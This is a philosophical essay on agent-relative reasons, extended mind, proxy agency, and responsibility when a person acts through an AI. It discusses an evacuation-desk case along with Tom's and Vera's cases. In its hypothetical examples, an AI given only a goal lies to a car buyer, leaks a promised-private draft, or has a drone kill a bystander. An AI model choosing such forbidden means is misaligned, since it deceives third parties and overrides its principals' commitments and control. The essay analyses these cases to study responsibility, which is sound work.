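# Human–AI composites and shared agency as the holder of agent-relative reasons

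## What is an agent-relative reason, and what would it mean for a person and an AI to hold one together?

An agent-relative reason is a reason for action whose full statement refers back to the agent who has it. The standard example is a parent's reason to save her own child. An agent-neutral reason contains no such reference. Anyone can have a reason to see lives saved, for example, and it is stated the same way whoever has it. Moral philosophers use the distinction to classify moral theories. Classical utilitarianism, which holds that everyone should promote the general happiness, allows only agent-neutral reasons, while everyday morality includes many agent-relative ones, such as those that come from promises, family ties and prohibitions on certain acts.

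The agents in this literature are nearly always individual people, and sometimes groups of people. But people now do much of their work alongside AI systems that can take steps on their own, which makes it less obvious whose promises, family and wrongdoing an agent-relative principle refers to. Here, a *composite* is a person and an AI acting together, and each of the two is a *member* of it. The question is whether a composite can be the agent that an agent-relative reason refers back to, or whether only a member can.

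### Nagel's formula

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the distinction its logical form in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, Nagel thought that a general principle stands behind every reason. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> For every person p and every event A: if A has feature R, then p has a prima facie reason to promote A.

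"Prima facie" means that the reason counts, though other reasons may outweigh it. "Promote" is meant broadly, so doing something is one way of promoting it. A reason is agent-relative if p appears in the condition, the part that follows "if", and agent-neutral otherwise. The p that follows "then" doesn't affect the classification, because every reason is a reason for somebody.

The encyclopedia's example is a phone call to a friend. Two different principles could lie behind it:

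- If A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- If A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

Calling a stranger who would enjoy the call just as much would satisfy the agent-neutral principle equally well, but not the agent-relative one.

Agent-relative reasons are still general, in that the same principle can apply to everyone even when it gives people opposing reasons. Nagel makes this point in *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 lectures in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Suppose everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest, and some event would be good for Jones and bad for Smith. Jones then has reason to want it to happen, and Smith has the same reason to want it not to happen.

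Ordinary wording can obscure whether a reason is agent-relative. Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* discusses a dispute about the last beer at a party, which would benefit any guest who drank it. The dispute is over whether each guest has reason to get the beer for himself, or everyone has reason to see that some guest or other gets it. The phrase "an agent who drinks it" fits both readings, but only the first is egoistic.

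Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", called a theory neutral if it gives all agents common aims and relative if it gives different agents different aims. He also warned that two agents with a common aim may still have different things to do, because they are able to do different things. An AI that can reseat four hundred passengers in a second has a different job from the person beside it, but both may be trying to get the same people out. For this reason, the encyclopedia treats a reference to the agent as trivial when it only marks the action as one the agent can perform. So a person and an AI's ability to do together what neither could do alone is no evidence that they hold an agent-relative reason together.

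Philip Pettit defined agent-relative reasons without using Nagel's general principle. On his account, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun such as "his" or "her" that refers back to the person who has it. The encyclopedia objects that this test fails on some respectable views of what reasons are. If a reason is just a fact, then "her brother is on the list" and "Ana's brother is on the list" state the same fact, and the second contains no such pronoun. Looking for the back-reference in the principle instead avoids this problem. The fact about the brother is available to everyone, but it gives Ana a special reason because the principle behind it refers to the agent's own relatives.

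### Constraints, partiality and permissions

A *constraint* is one of several kinds of agent-relative principle. It prohibits a person from doing something even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind by others. *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton 2020) gives the example of Sylvia, who has promised to be at a friend's party and has hailed the last cab. Two strangers, both going to the same place, need the cab to keep promises of their own. If Sylvia gives it up, they will keep their promises but she will break hers. That would minimize the number of broken promises, but a constraint on promise-breaking requires her to take the cab herself.

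Nagel was puzzled by how there can be a reason against twisting a child's arm that is not equally a reason to stop other people from twisting it. His answer appeals to intention. In his example, someone twists the arm to make the child's grandmother give up her car keys, because injured friends are waiting down the road. He has to be guided by the child's pain, and if it didn't hurt, he would twist harder. The result may be better than the alternative when viewed from outside, but from his own point of view as he acts, he is aiming at something bad. Nagel thought this explained why we feel bound by constraints, but left open whether it justified them. He was writing about single persons. If he was even roughly right, though, a composite of a person and an AI could be subject to a constraint of its own only if it had something like a point of view from which it does the aiming, over and above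 the person's aims and the AI's.

Philosophers dispute whether constraints rest on agent-relative reasons. The encyclopedia calls the view that they do close to an orthodoxy, but Mack (1998) criticises the attempt to derive restrictions on conduct from such reasons, and Buckland argues that agent-relativity cannot ground them at all. The encyclopedia also offers a principle on which the fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to perform it. The condition in this principle does not refer back to the agent, yet the principle does not require anyone to reduce the number of assaults. The critics may well be right about the explanation, but this matters less here than one might expect. On every version somebody has to perform the forbidden act, and we still need to know whether the person, the AI or the two together performed it.

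*Partiality* means giving extra weight to people or projects because of one's own relation to them. According to McNaughton and Rawling's essay *Deontology*, for example, you have a special moral reason to look after your daughter's interests because she is yours. The essay contrasts this with a theory that merely values parental care wherever it occurs, which could require you to neglect your own children if doing so raised the total amount of parental care. A course handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* reports that Nagel was less confident about obligations to those close to us than about his other examples, and thought a purely neutral view might accommodate them.

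There are also *personal permissions*, which leave an agent free to pursue his own ends when he could do more good elsewhere. Nagel's example is someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist. His reason to practise may be as strong as his reason to get rid of a headache, but everyone has some reason to want the headache gone, while hardly anyone else has a reason to want him at the piano. *Deontology* adds that a permission not to do the most good need not mention the agent in any special way, though the usual argument for it does, because it appeals to the weight each of us may give to our own interests. A permission limits what morality can demand of an agent, whereas a constraint restricts what he may do, even in pursuit of the general good.

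An appendix to *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) sets out principles of these kinds for AI, in a constitution for a "deontological agent". The constitution includes special obligations, such as those to one's children, and an article that forbids breaking a constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. A language model has no children, so the clause about them doesn't apply to it. The article on others' violations can apply, but it presupposes a line between the agent's own acts and everyone else's, which is hard to draw when a person and a model produce an act together.

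### Three ways to fill the agent place

In an invented case, Ana runs an evacuation desk with an AI agent that can reassign seats without asking her. One seat on the last flight is open, and three others could be reassigned. A family of three holds those three, and Ana has promised the family that their seats are safe. Her brother, who is in good health, is on the waiting list, along with at least four people whose medical need is greater than his or the family's. The AI has a standing rule to seat people by medical need.

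In the principle "each x has reason that x not break x's promises", the position that x occupies is the *agent place*, the slot for whoever the principle addresses. *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality* (Hammerton 2018) gives an example with two people. The rule that each agent must not kill innocent people gives Fred the aim that Fred does not kill innocent people, and gives Hema the different aim that Hema does not. The form of the rule also allows an AI or a pair to fill the slot, though Hammerton uses neither and the extension to Ana's desk is new here. But the same thing must go in at every x, so "The AI has reason not to break Ana's promises" is not an instance of the principle. Getting that result requires a further principle about acting for others, an agent-neutral reason to see promises kept, or an account on which Ana's promise belongs to the pair.

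Filling the place in three ways, and adding a principle of partiality and one about standing rules, gives the following.

| Principle | x is Ana | x is the AI | x is the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x keeps x's promises | Hold the family's three seats | Nothing; the AI has made no promise | Hold the three seats, if Ana's promise was also the pair's |
| x gives extra weight to x's relatives | Favour her brother for the open seat | Nothing; the AI has no relatives | Nothing, unless the AI counts as part of Ana |
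| x follows x's standing rules | Nothing; the rule is the AI's | Give all four seats to the people in greatest need | Seat by need, if the AI's rule is also the pair's |
| Who flies | The family and, if partiality wins, the brother | The four neediest people | The family and the neediest person on the list |

The last column assumes that the pair takes over both the promise and the rule, and that the promise comes first where they conflict. On those assumptions, the pair's answer differs from both Ana's and the AI's. This difference matters if the pair is an agent, though it doesn't show whether the pair is one. The family's seats depend on whether the promise binds the agent doing the reassigning, and the brother's chances depend on whether he is that agent's brother.

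None of these entries is a final verdict. Anyone in a position to help has a neutral reason to get the sickest people out, and Nagel allows that strong enough neutral reasons can override a constraint. The reasons in Ana's own column also conflict. Nagel suggests that unfair discrimination in an official role may itself violate a constraint, and an evacuation officer who moves her brother up the list seems to be a good example.

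The AI's rule is ambiguous in the same way as the last beer example. "Seat people by medical need" might set the agent-neutral aim that the neediest people get seats, whichever desk seats them. Or it might forbid this AI to seat anyone out of order, even when one exception would let two other desks keep to their own order. The AI has something with the structure of a constraint only on the second reading. Whether an AI has moral reasons at all, rather than just instructions it follows, is a separate question.

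The three columns can also apply at once. The principle covers every agent, so if the pair is an agent in addition to Ana and the AI, its reasons are added to theirs, and Ana's promise still binds her. *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* (Dietz 2021) describes a human case with this structure, in which a parent has a special reason to save her child but the rescue party she belongs to does not.

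Ana and the AI hold a reason *together* when a single thing, the composite, fills the agent place at every occurrence of x. It isn't enough that each has a reason to protect the family's seats. If two people each have reason to take a walk because each would enjoy it, in ordinary speech they share a reason, but there are two holders and two enjoyments.

There are four main candidates for that thing. In an *extended person*, Ana is the only agent and the AI counts as part of her, so her promise and her brother are also the extended person's. With a *shared intention*, Ana and the AI remain two agents, and their linked attitudes make running the desk something they do together. A *network* is a wider arrangement of people and machines, perhaps including the airline and whoever wrote the seating software, that may do right or wrong as a whole. A *group agent* is a system with beliefs, aims and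 decisions of its own, so the desk might hold to a promise or a policy that neither Ana nor the AI would hold to alone.

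## When does an AI become part of the person who uses it?

An extended person is the simplest of the four candidates, because if Ana's AI is part of Ana, there is no second party whose rules could compete with her promises. But people use many things that never become part of them, and philosophers have argued for almost thirty years about which things do.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that some of a person's thinking happens outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not just to position it. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the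 computer does, most of us would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull. According to this *parity argument*, if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should call it cognitive wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers extended their argument from cognitive processes to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also wants to see it and remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto, because the notebook does for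 him what memory does for her. A double of Otto who had once written down 51st Street by mistake would walk to 51st Street, even though nothing inside his head differed from Otto's.

Four features of the case support this verdict:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
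- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers thought the first three were crucial but had doubts about the fourth, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously endorsing them. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not qualify.

Nothing on the list rules out another agent. Clark and Chalmers accepted that one partner in a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. They also thought that the self extends with the mind, so that Otto himself is a system made up of an organism and a notebook.

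### AI extenders

Unlike a notebook, which only stores things, an AI can do some of the reasoning. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, pointed out that the parity argument compares an outside process with something a brain could do, so it doesn't apply to abilities that no brain has, such as reseating four hundred passengers in a second. They adopted a broader view, on which a tool can extend a person's mind by adding a new ability. They defined a *cognitive extender* as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to someone so as to enable or improve cognition, and whose whole benefit disappears when the element is removed. The person may then be worse off than before she used it, if her unaided skill has declined.

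Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A extended by E, and A + E for a collective in which A and E work side by side. In their translation example, someone who sends a novel to a machine translator and gets it back in another language has outsourced the job rather than extended her mind. If she works through the text with the translator, knows where it tends to fail and corrects it as she goes, she is A[E]. If she studies its output until she can translate that way unaided, she has internalised the method and no longer needs the machine. Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that A should own whatever A[E] creates, while A and E would share the output of A + E. They think an extended human would plausibly remain responsible for what she does, and they worry that companies will exploit this by putting a nominal human in front of a system that the law forbids them to run without one.

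Hernández-Orallo and Vold call E's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing the case as extension and not collaboration. Yet they also allow that a parent can extend a child, and a parent is as autonomous as anything we know of. They don't spell out how these claims fit together, but the best way to reconcile them is to consider autonomy in a particular task. A father who reminds his daughter of her teacher's name is acting as her memory, but he isn't acting as an extension of her when he decides which school she will attend.

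Integration is also a matter of degree. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, lists several dimensions of it, including how much information flows between person and tool, how much the person trusts the tool, how long she has used it, and whether she still has to think about how to use it. Traffic signs in an unfamiliar city rank low on these dimensions, and a personalised map on one's phone higher. Heersmink sees clear cases at both ends and no sharp threshold between them.

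### Devices that make or unmake a moral agent

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, asked how an extender can affect its user's standing as a moral agent. They adopted the A[E] notation and held that an extended agent's actions are not shared agency, because the extender isn't autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä, two of the paper's four authors, have also argued separately against hybrid moral agents. On the paper's definition, a moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusion. The paper then imagines six people who each gain or lose one of these capacities.

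| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, whose severe borderline personality disorder impairs her free choice | A shirt that improves her impulse control | She can choose freely |
| Riku, who often can't tell that he has upset someone | A helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and voices | He can take other people's feelings into account when he deliberates |
| Lisa, whose depression keeps her from acting on her decisions | A "motivation pump" that suggests good moments to act and injects mood-raising chemicals | She can act on her moral reasons |
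| Reko, who is struggling with a crowded schedule | An assistant that plans his days and drafts his messages | His choices come from the device and no longer from him |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes feeds him events that never happened | He deliberates from false beliefs |
| Sari, who is tired of the effort of being good | A "moral enhancer" that takes over her demanding decisions | She loses the motivation to act on its prompts, which don't feel like her own |

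The devices are hypothetical, but the technology for many of them exists. Reko's assistant will sound familiar to anyone who has let an AI manage their calendar and inbox.

Telakivi and colleagues noticed that we describe the two halves of the table differently. We readily accept that Mari and her shirt together are a moral agent in a domain where Mari alone was not. But we are more likely to say that Reko is a moral agent hindered by his assistant than that the two form a system that fails to be a moral agent. So we count the shirt as part of the agent but not the assistant, even though each is coupled to a person and does some of that person's cognitive work.

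Their explanation is that the parts of a cognitive system need not be the parts of an agent. We identify the parts of a cognitive system by asking which components carry out a process, but we identify an agent by asking who is in control and able to respond to reasons. If the three capacities are what make something a moral agent, then the agent includes whatever supplies them and excludes whatever blocks them.

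We already treat parts of the brain this way, so the rule is less ad hoc than it can look when it lets in good devices and excludes bad ones. In another of the paper's examples, a coach blames a young athlete's outbursts on his ADHD and not on him, though the ADHD is in the athlete's head just as much as his good intentions are. Atrophy is a bigger difficulty. According to the paper, Reko would probably recover his capacity to choose if he gave up the assistant, but he might find it hard. If he couldn't recover it at all, there would no longer be a suppressed agent for the device to interfere with.

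The paper doesn't discuss agent-relative reasons, but it is easy to add one. Suppose Mari has promised her sister not to shout at her. Without the shirt, Mari may have an excuse for breaking the promise, but with it she can keep the promise and has to answer for it if she doesn't. So a device can affect whether a person is fit to fill the agent place in some part of her life. It doesn't put a new agent there, because Mari already had the sister and the promise before she owned the shirt.

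### A mind that extends further than the person

Telakivi and colleagues distinguish the cognitive system from the agent. Buller (2011), in *Neurotechnology, Invasiveness and the Extended Mind*, had already distinguished the mind from the person. Buller grants that some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook. Concluding that Otto the person also extends into the notebook requires assuming that persons and minds always have the same boundary, which the parity argument doesn't establish.

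Buller also has a reason to doubt it. In the moral sense, a person is something that others can violate, and this has to do with being a subject of experiences. A notebook can hold Otto's beliefs because a belief is a disposition, which can go unused until he needs it. But an experience has to be happening to somebody, and Clark and Chalmers themselves allowed that experiences may depend only on what is inside the head. There is a better case for counting a blind person's cane as part of the person than the notebook, because the cane's user feels the world through it. The case is also better for a robotic arm that its owner moves at will and that feels like the original. Buller's paper is about neural prostheses and doesn't discuss AI agents, but by this standard most AI agents are like the notebook, since a user like Ana may depend on hers completely and still feel nothing when it reassigns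 a seat.

Other philosophers disagree about whether the self extends as far as the mind. Gertler, a critic of Clark and Chalmers, takes both sides of the extended mind debate to agree that the mind and the self share a boundary, which is why its location matters so much. Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, denies that anyone who accepts an extended mind must also accept an extended agent.

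Much of this doesn't have to be settled here, because Otto has the same brother and has made the same promises either way. If Buller is right, the notebook holds part of Otto's mind but isn't part of Otto himself. If Clark and Chalmers are right, it is part of him. The dispute matters more for what other people may do to him. On Buller's view, tearing up the notebook is destruction of property, while on Clark and Chalmers's view it is closer to an assault.

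### Is the whole extended agency responsible?

On a more radical view, a person acting with a tool is a different subject from the person alone. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, starts from the premise that responsibility for an act lies with whoever or whatever did it. A student who finds a book through a library's online catalogue couldn't have done so without the database, hardware and software. Hanson therefore attributes the act, and responsibility for it, to an "extended agency" made up of the student and all of these together.

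Hanson applies this to a murder by two people. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that responsibility requires freedom and awareness of consequences, and that only the two humans have these, so the car isn't guilty by itself. But responsibility also requires having done the deed, and the two humans and the car did it together. He therefore assigns responsibility to the whole rather than only to its human parts. He treats a rescue from a well the same way, counting the rope as part of the responsible agency.

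Hanson makes the premise behind this clearer in his earlier article, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008). He takes a consequentialist view of responsibility, on which moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that even someone who understands morality in consequentialist terms needn't accept Hanson's conclusion, because an object may be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

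Hanson could answer that he assigns responsibility to the whole, not to the object. But he still needs a rule for what belongs to the whole, and causal necessity is a poor one. In his murder case, the killers' plan depended on the victim giving chase. The victim was as necessary to the killing as the car was, yet nobody would include him in the agency responsible for his own murder. Hanson says that we can disregard trivial or constant factors, such as the make of the car or the force of gravity, but the chase was neither. The victim is excluded because he wasn't trying to bring about his own death, and this reason again depends on aims, which the car doesn't have.

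Hanson has a better argument about systems that learn. A human programmer and a learning system may influence each other for so long that nobody can say which of them contributed what, and Hanson thinks we must then hold the whole responsible. He points out that we already blame a person without working out how much her genes, her upbringing and the impulse of the moment each contributed. The comparison is fair, but we could already identify the person, who has a past and commitments of her own. Even if we can't divide the credit for an organ-allocation list between the hospital staff and the software, that doesn't show that they share anything like a past or commitments.

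Punishment raises a similar problem. Hanson suggests that suspending a driver's licence breaks up an offending relationship between driver and car. Heersmink replies that only the driver minds the suspension. Heersmink accepts that a person and a tool can together be an agent if the tool is densely integrated and the person uses it without having to think about it, but argues that only the human who controls this extended system can be responsible for what it does. Apple's maps, released in 2012, directed drivers bound for the airport in Fairbanks, Alaska, onto a taxiway. Heersmink thinks it reasonable to hold people at Apple responsible, and to some degree a driver who follows such directions without question, but not the map.

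Hanson doesn't consider how agent-relative reasons persist when a person changes equipment. He describes a woman who rides a bicycle, drives a car and later, as president, can order a nuclear attack. He explains her far greater responsibility in the last case by saying that there are three subjects, one for each piece of equipment. But suppose she made a promise while cycling. If the woman in the car is a different subject, the principle that each subject should keep its own promises gives her no reason to keep this one. That can't be right, because the promise belongs to the woman, and we expect her to keep it whatever she is driving. A simpler explanation of her greater responsibility is that the same person has more power to do harm and so has to take more care. Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, goes further than Hanson and treats individuals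 as only one of many possible loci of action and responsibility. That view also has to explain how promises survive when people change tools.

### AI that plans and acts by itself

In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and Vold contrasted extenders, such as navigation apps and interactive translators, with autonomous systems, such as delivery robots. Today's AI agents can resemble either. An agent may draw on years of its user's messages and preferences, and may also work through a long task without her.

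Ordinary descriptions of AI agents suggest that the user and the agent are two separate parties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, which can be another AI. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, it would be odd to count that agent as part of the person because her question started the process. Hernández-Orallo and Vold used the term "outsourcing" for making a request and waiting for the result.

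Several recent works nevertheless describe AI of this kind as an extension of its users. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that we should govern language models as elements of extended human agency, not as autonomous moral subjects, though he takes seriously critics' warning that companies design many digital tools to serve interests other than the user's. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI passes from modelling a person's cognition to being part of it: the two adapt to each other, the AI is functionally equivalent to what it models, and the two are causally coupled. The evidence so far, from areas such as scheduling and communication, shows that the preconditions are in place, but it will take long-term studies to determine whether any system has become part of a person's cognition. The criteria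 leave out control. A secretary who has worked for someone for twenty years might meet all three and would still be a separate person, free to refuse an instruction or resign.

In some ways an AI agent is more like Otto than like his notebook. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the external storage of such systems, which holds logs of past interactions and retrieved facts, to the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example. If the AI has its own notebook, it isn't obvious that the AI extends the person rather than the other way around. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition even allows a human to extend an AI system, and an employee whose only job is to click "approve" on whatever the system proposes comes close to doing so.

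An AI can plan for its user and still be an extender. Telakivi and colleagues count a taxi driver's navigation app as an extender, though it plans every route she takes. She still decides where she is going, and she can leave the route when it looks wrong. *Self++* (2026) describes an arrangement meant to preserve this kind of control in more autonomous work. An AI drafts a routing queue for an air traffic control manager and flags conflicts for manual handling. It gives the manager a chance to reverse anything before transmitting it, so the manager has the final say, at least formally.

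A person can have that power without using it. *Doom Researching* (2026), which reports Andy Clark's more recent view that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, distinguishes someone who has an AI convert a unit from someone who relies on it to determine what to think. In *Agentic AI and Delegation Paradox*, Peine and Abhari (2026) try to explain why similarly structured agentic systems have such different cognitive effects on different users. They attribute the difference partly to how well each user regulates the delegation, including what they call "mandate control". So we can't tell whether an AI is an extender just by inspecting the software.

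Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he automatically endorses what he finds in it. But a manager who automatically endorses every plan her AI produces isn't in control. Otto's automatic trust is harmless because he wrote the entries himself and is relying on his own earlier judgement. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require this earlier endorsement, their fourth condition, but it looks like the most important of the four for AI that generates plans. If a person automatically trusts a plan without having already endorsed either it or a policy that settles it, she never made the decision.

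The answer for Ana's desk depends on how the desk is run. If she asks the AI who is waiting and moves the passengers herself, it is plausibly an extender, provided that she relies on it as steadily as Otto relies on his notebook. If it drafts reassignments for her approval, the answer depends on whether she really considers them. In the original case, the AI reassigns seats without asking, under a standing rule that isn't hers, which makes the case A + E, at least for the reassigning. The same AI might still be an extender when she uses it to recall passengers' names.

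When the AI does qualify as part of Ana, the pair has no reasons separate from hers. If she has adopted the rule of seating people by medical need, the rule is hers, just as an entry in the notebook is Otto's, and she has to reconcile it with her promise. She can now do in a second what would have taken her all night, which may change what she ought to do, much as becoming a faster worker would. But she still has the reasons that come from having promised three people their seats and from being the sister of a man on the waiting list.

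## Do a person's promises and prohibitions cover what an AI does for them?

An AI that reseats passengers under a rule of its own isn't part of Ana, so its acts aren't automatically hers. Her promise to the family may cover them all the same. That depends on what a principle of the form "x must not do this" rules out, and there are at least three ways to read it:

- On the *performance reading*, x must not perform the act.
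- On the *direction reading*, x must also not get anyone or anything else to perform it.
- On the *prevention reading*, x must also not let it happen when x could stop it.

The prevention reading needs a limit, so here it covers only what x's own AI does. If it covered everybody's acts, Sylvia would have had to answer for the two strangers' promises too when she took the last cab, and the constraint would have become an instruction to minimize broken promises overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* mentions a similar view, the "utilitarianism of rights", which counts the non-violation of rights as part of the good to maximize. Even the limited reading is disputable, because philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is morally different from merely allowing it, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

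### A promise, a lie and a killing

Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who moves his arm to pump water, in order to poison a household, overthrow a regime and bring peace. Herzog asks which elements of this action the man could outsource to others who might not know the rest. If he tells a machine to pump the poisoned water, he hands over the arm movements, but if he tells it to bring down the regime, he also hands over the choice of poison.

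Three invented cases show the difference this makes. Tom has promised a colleague not to show anyone her draft, and he is also selling a car that has been in a crash. Vera, an army officer, commands an armed drone that plans its own missions. In the first version of each case, the person orders the act. Tom tells his AI to send the draft to an editor and to tell a buyer that the car has never been in a crash, and Vera orders the drone to kill a bystander who is blocking a road. In the second version, the person sets only a goal, and the AI chooses the same act as a means to it. Tom asks his AI to get the editor interested and to sell the car for a good price, and Vera asks the drone to get a convoy through safely.

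| Case | Did the person perform it? | Did the person direct it? | Could the person have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom orders the AI to send the draft | Yes, he shared it by having it sent | Yes | Yes |
| Tom orders the lie | Yes, if the message goes out as his | Yes | Yes |
| Vera orders the killing | Yes if the drone is only a weapon, no if it is a second agent | Yes | Yes |
| The AI sends the draft to win over the editor | Not intentionally | No, only the approach to the editor | Yes, if he had a chance to check the email |
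| The AI lies to get a good price | No, because lying has to be intentional | No, only the sale | Yes, if he could check, and he can still correct it |
| The drone kills to clear the road | Not intentionally | No, only the convoy's passage | Yes, if she could have forbidden it or called the drone off |

The killing that Vera orders shows why the performance reading is too narrow. Ludwig (2017) points out in *Proxy Agency* that many ordinary verbs apply only when no other agent comes between the person and the result. You can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. If "kill" works this way, Vera kills when she fires a gun but only orders a killing when another agent carries it out. The performance reading would then let her escape the prohibition by buying a drone sophisticated enough to count as an agent. Nobody should accept that, so the prohibition on killing has to extend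 at least to directing a killing.

The direction reading also has a gap when the AI picks the means. Nagel explained constraints by what an agent aims at, and Vera isn't aiming at anyone's death. She may not know there is a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The first condition is harder to meet when a person has less control over a machine, and the second when they understand it less. Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

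One response is to consider the person's earlier decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, compare such cases to a drunk driver who was in no state to make decisions when he crashed but had earlier decided to drink. Vera similarly decided to launch a drone without restricting what it could do to bystanders. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more generally that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology.

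That seems right about who should answer for the death, but Vera would be answering for carelessness, perhaps appalling carelessness, whereas the constraint forbids killing on purpose. A person could avoid violating the strictest prohibitions just by never thinking about means. We could close this loophole by extending the direction reading to also forbid giving a goal to something one expects to pursue it by forbidden means. If Tom knows that his AI lies to buyers and asks it for a good price anyway, he comes very close to ordering the lie.

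Promises are different because the person who makes one can choose its scope. If Tom promises "I won't show anyone your draft," there is some room to argue about what his AI may do. There is almost none if he promises "Nobody will see your draft." If his AI then sends the draft out, Tom hasn't kept his promise, even if he has a good excuse.

The lie that the AI chose may also have no liar, since Tom didn't know about the statement and it's unclear whether the AI has the beliefs and intentions that lying requires. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. So the buyer has no good reason to believe the message unless Tom accepts responsibility for it. But Sparrow and Flenady also worry about holding people responsible for claims they never asserted, and Tom could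 fairly object to that if he had told the AI to be honest.

### Acting through a proxy

People have long sold, announced and promised things through others. Ludwig calls this *proxy agency*, in which, under the right conditions, what one party does counts as another party doing something. In his simplest case, a group appoints a spokesperson and gives her a message. When she delivers it to an audience that recognises her as the spokesperson, the group has announced it. This works because everyone involved accepts that it does, much as a piece of paper is a $20 bill because people treat it as one. Ludwig calls a function that depends on such acceptance a *status function*. A spokesperson has a *status role*, which is more demanding because an agent has to accept it and use her own agency to fill it.

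A proxy may have a lot of discretion. If Ludwig gives someone power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying whatever she buys. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally make those particular trades. If Tom's AI can be a proxy, he has likewise sold the car, though he didn't intentionally sell it to this buyer at this price.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) makes compensation depend on whether the proxy stayed within the power granted by the principal, the party it acts for. If it did, the principal is the author of the act and must compensate anyone the act harms. If it didn't, the proxy is the author and owes the principal compensation, though the principal may also be liable for poor supervision. This is hard to apply to software that owns nothing. If Tom forbade lying and the AI's lie helped make the sale,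 the AI can't compensate him, and only Tom can pay the buyer. He should pay because he didn't supervise the AI, which brings us back to the prevention reading.

Proxy agency also doesn't cover the killing that Vera ordered. Garcia-Godinez holds that nobody can authorise an act that they have no standing to perform themselves, so someone who orders a murder hasn't murdered by proxy. He doesn't excuse that person, but he separates complicity in wrongdoing from proxy relations, which have to be legitimate. Proxy agency therefore better explains how an AI could make a promise for someone than how it could commit a murder for them.

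An AI also may not qualify as a proxy at all. Garcia-Godinez holds that both parties must be agents who can act intentionally, and that a dog can't be its owner's proxy because nobody can authorise it to do anything. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't settle who is responsible for their promises and statements, which create commitments to particular people.

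Ludwig's account suggests a way around this, though he doesn't apply it to AI. Objects can have status functions without accepting anything. A royal seal is one of his examples, and a sealed letter can commit a king. Tom and his buyer could likewise accept that messages from Tom's AI count as Tom's offers. But unlike a seal, the AI writes the message, so Tom would be committing himself to wording he hadn't seen. He would be wise to set limits first.

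### The one who decides and the one who executes

In *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022), the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward approaches the problem by separating two functions of agency, deciding what to do and carrying it out, rather than by asking whether one person's act counts as another's. Usually one person does both, but the book's first chapter explains how they can be split. A *deliberator* gives an *executor* the role of acting on the deliberator's reasons, and the executor accepts it. In *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* (2022), he argues that promises, requests, agreements and commitments in shared action can all create this arrangement by giving the executor a *protected reason*. This is a reason to do something, backed by a second reason to disregard most of the considerations against it.

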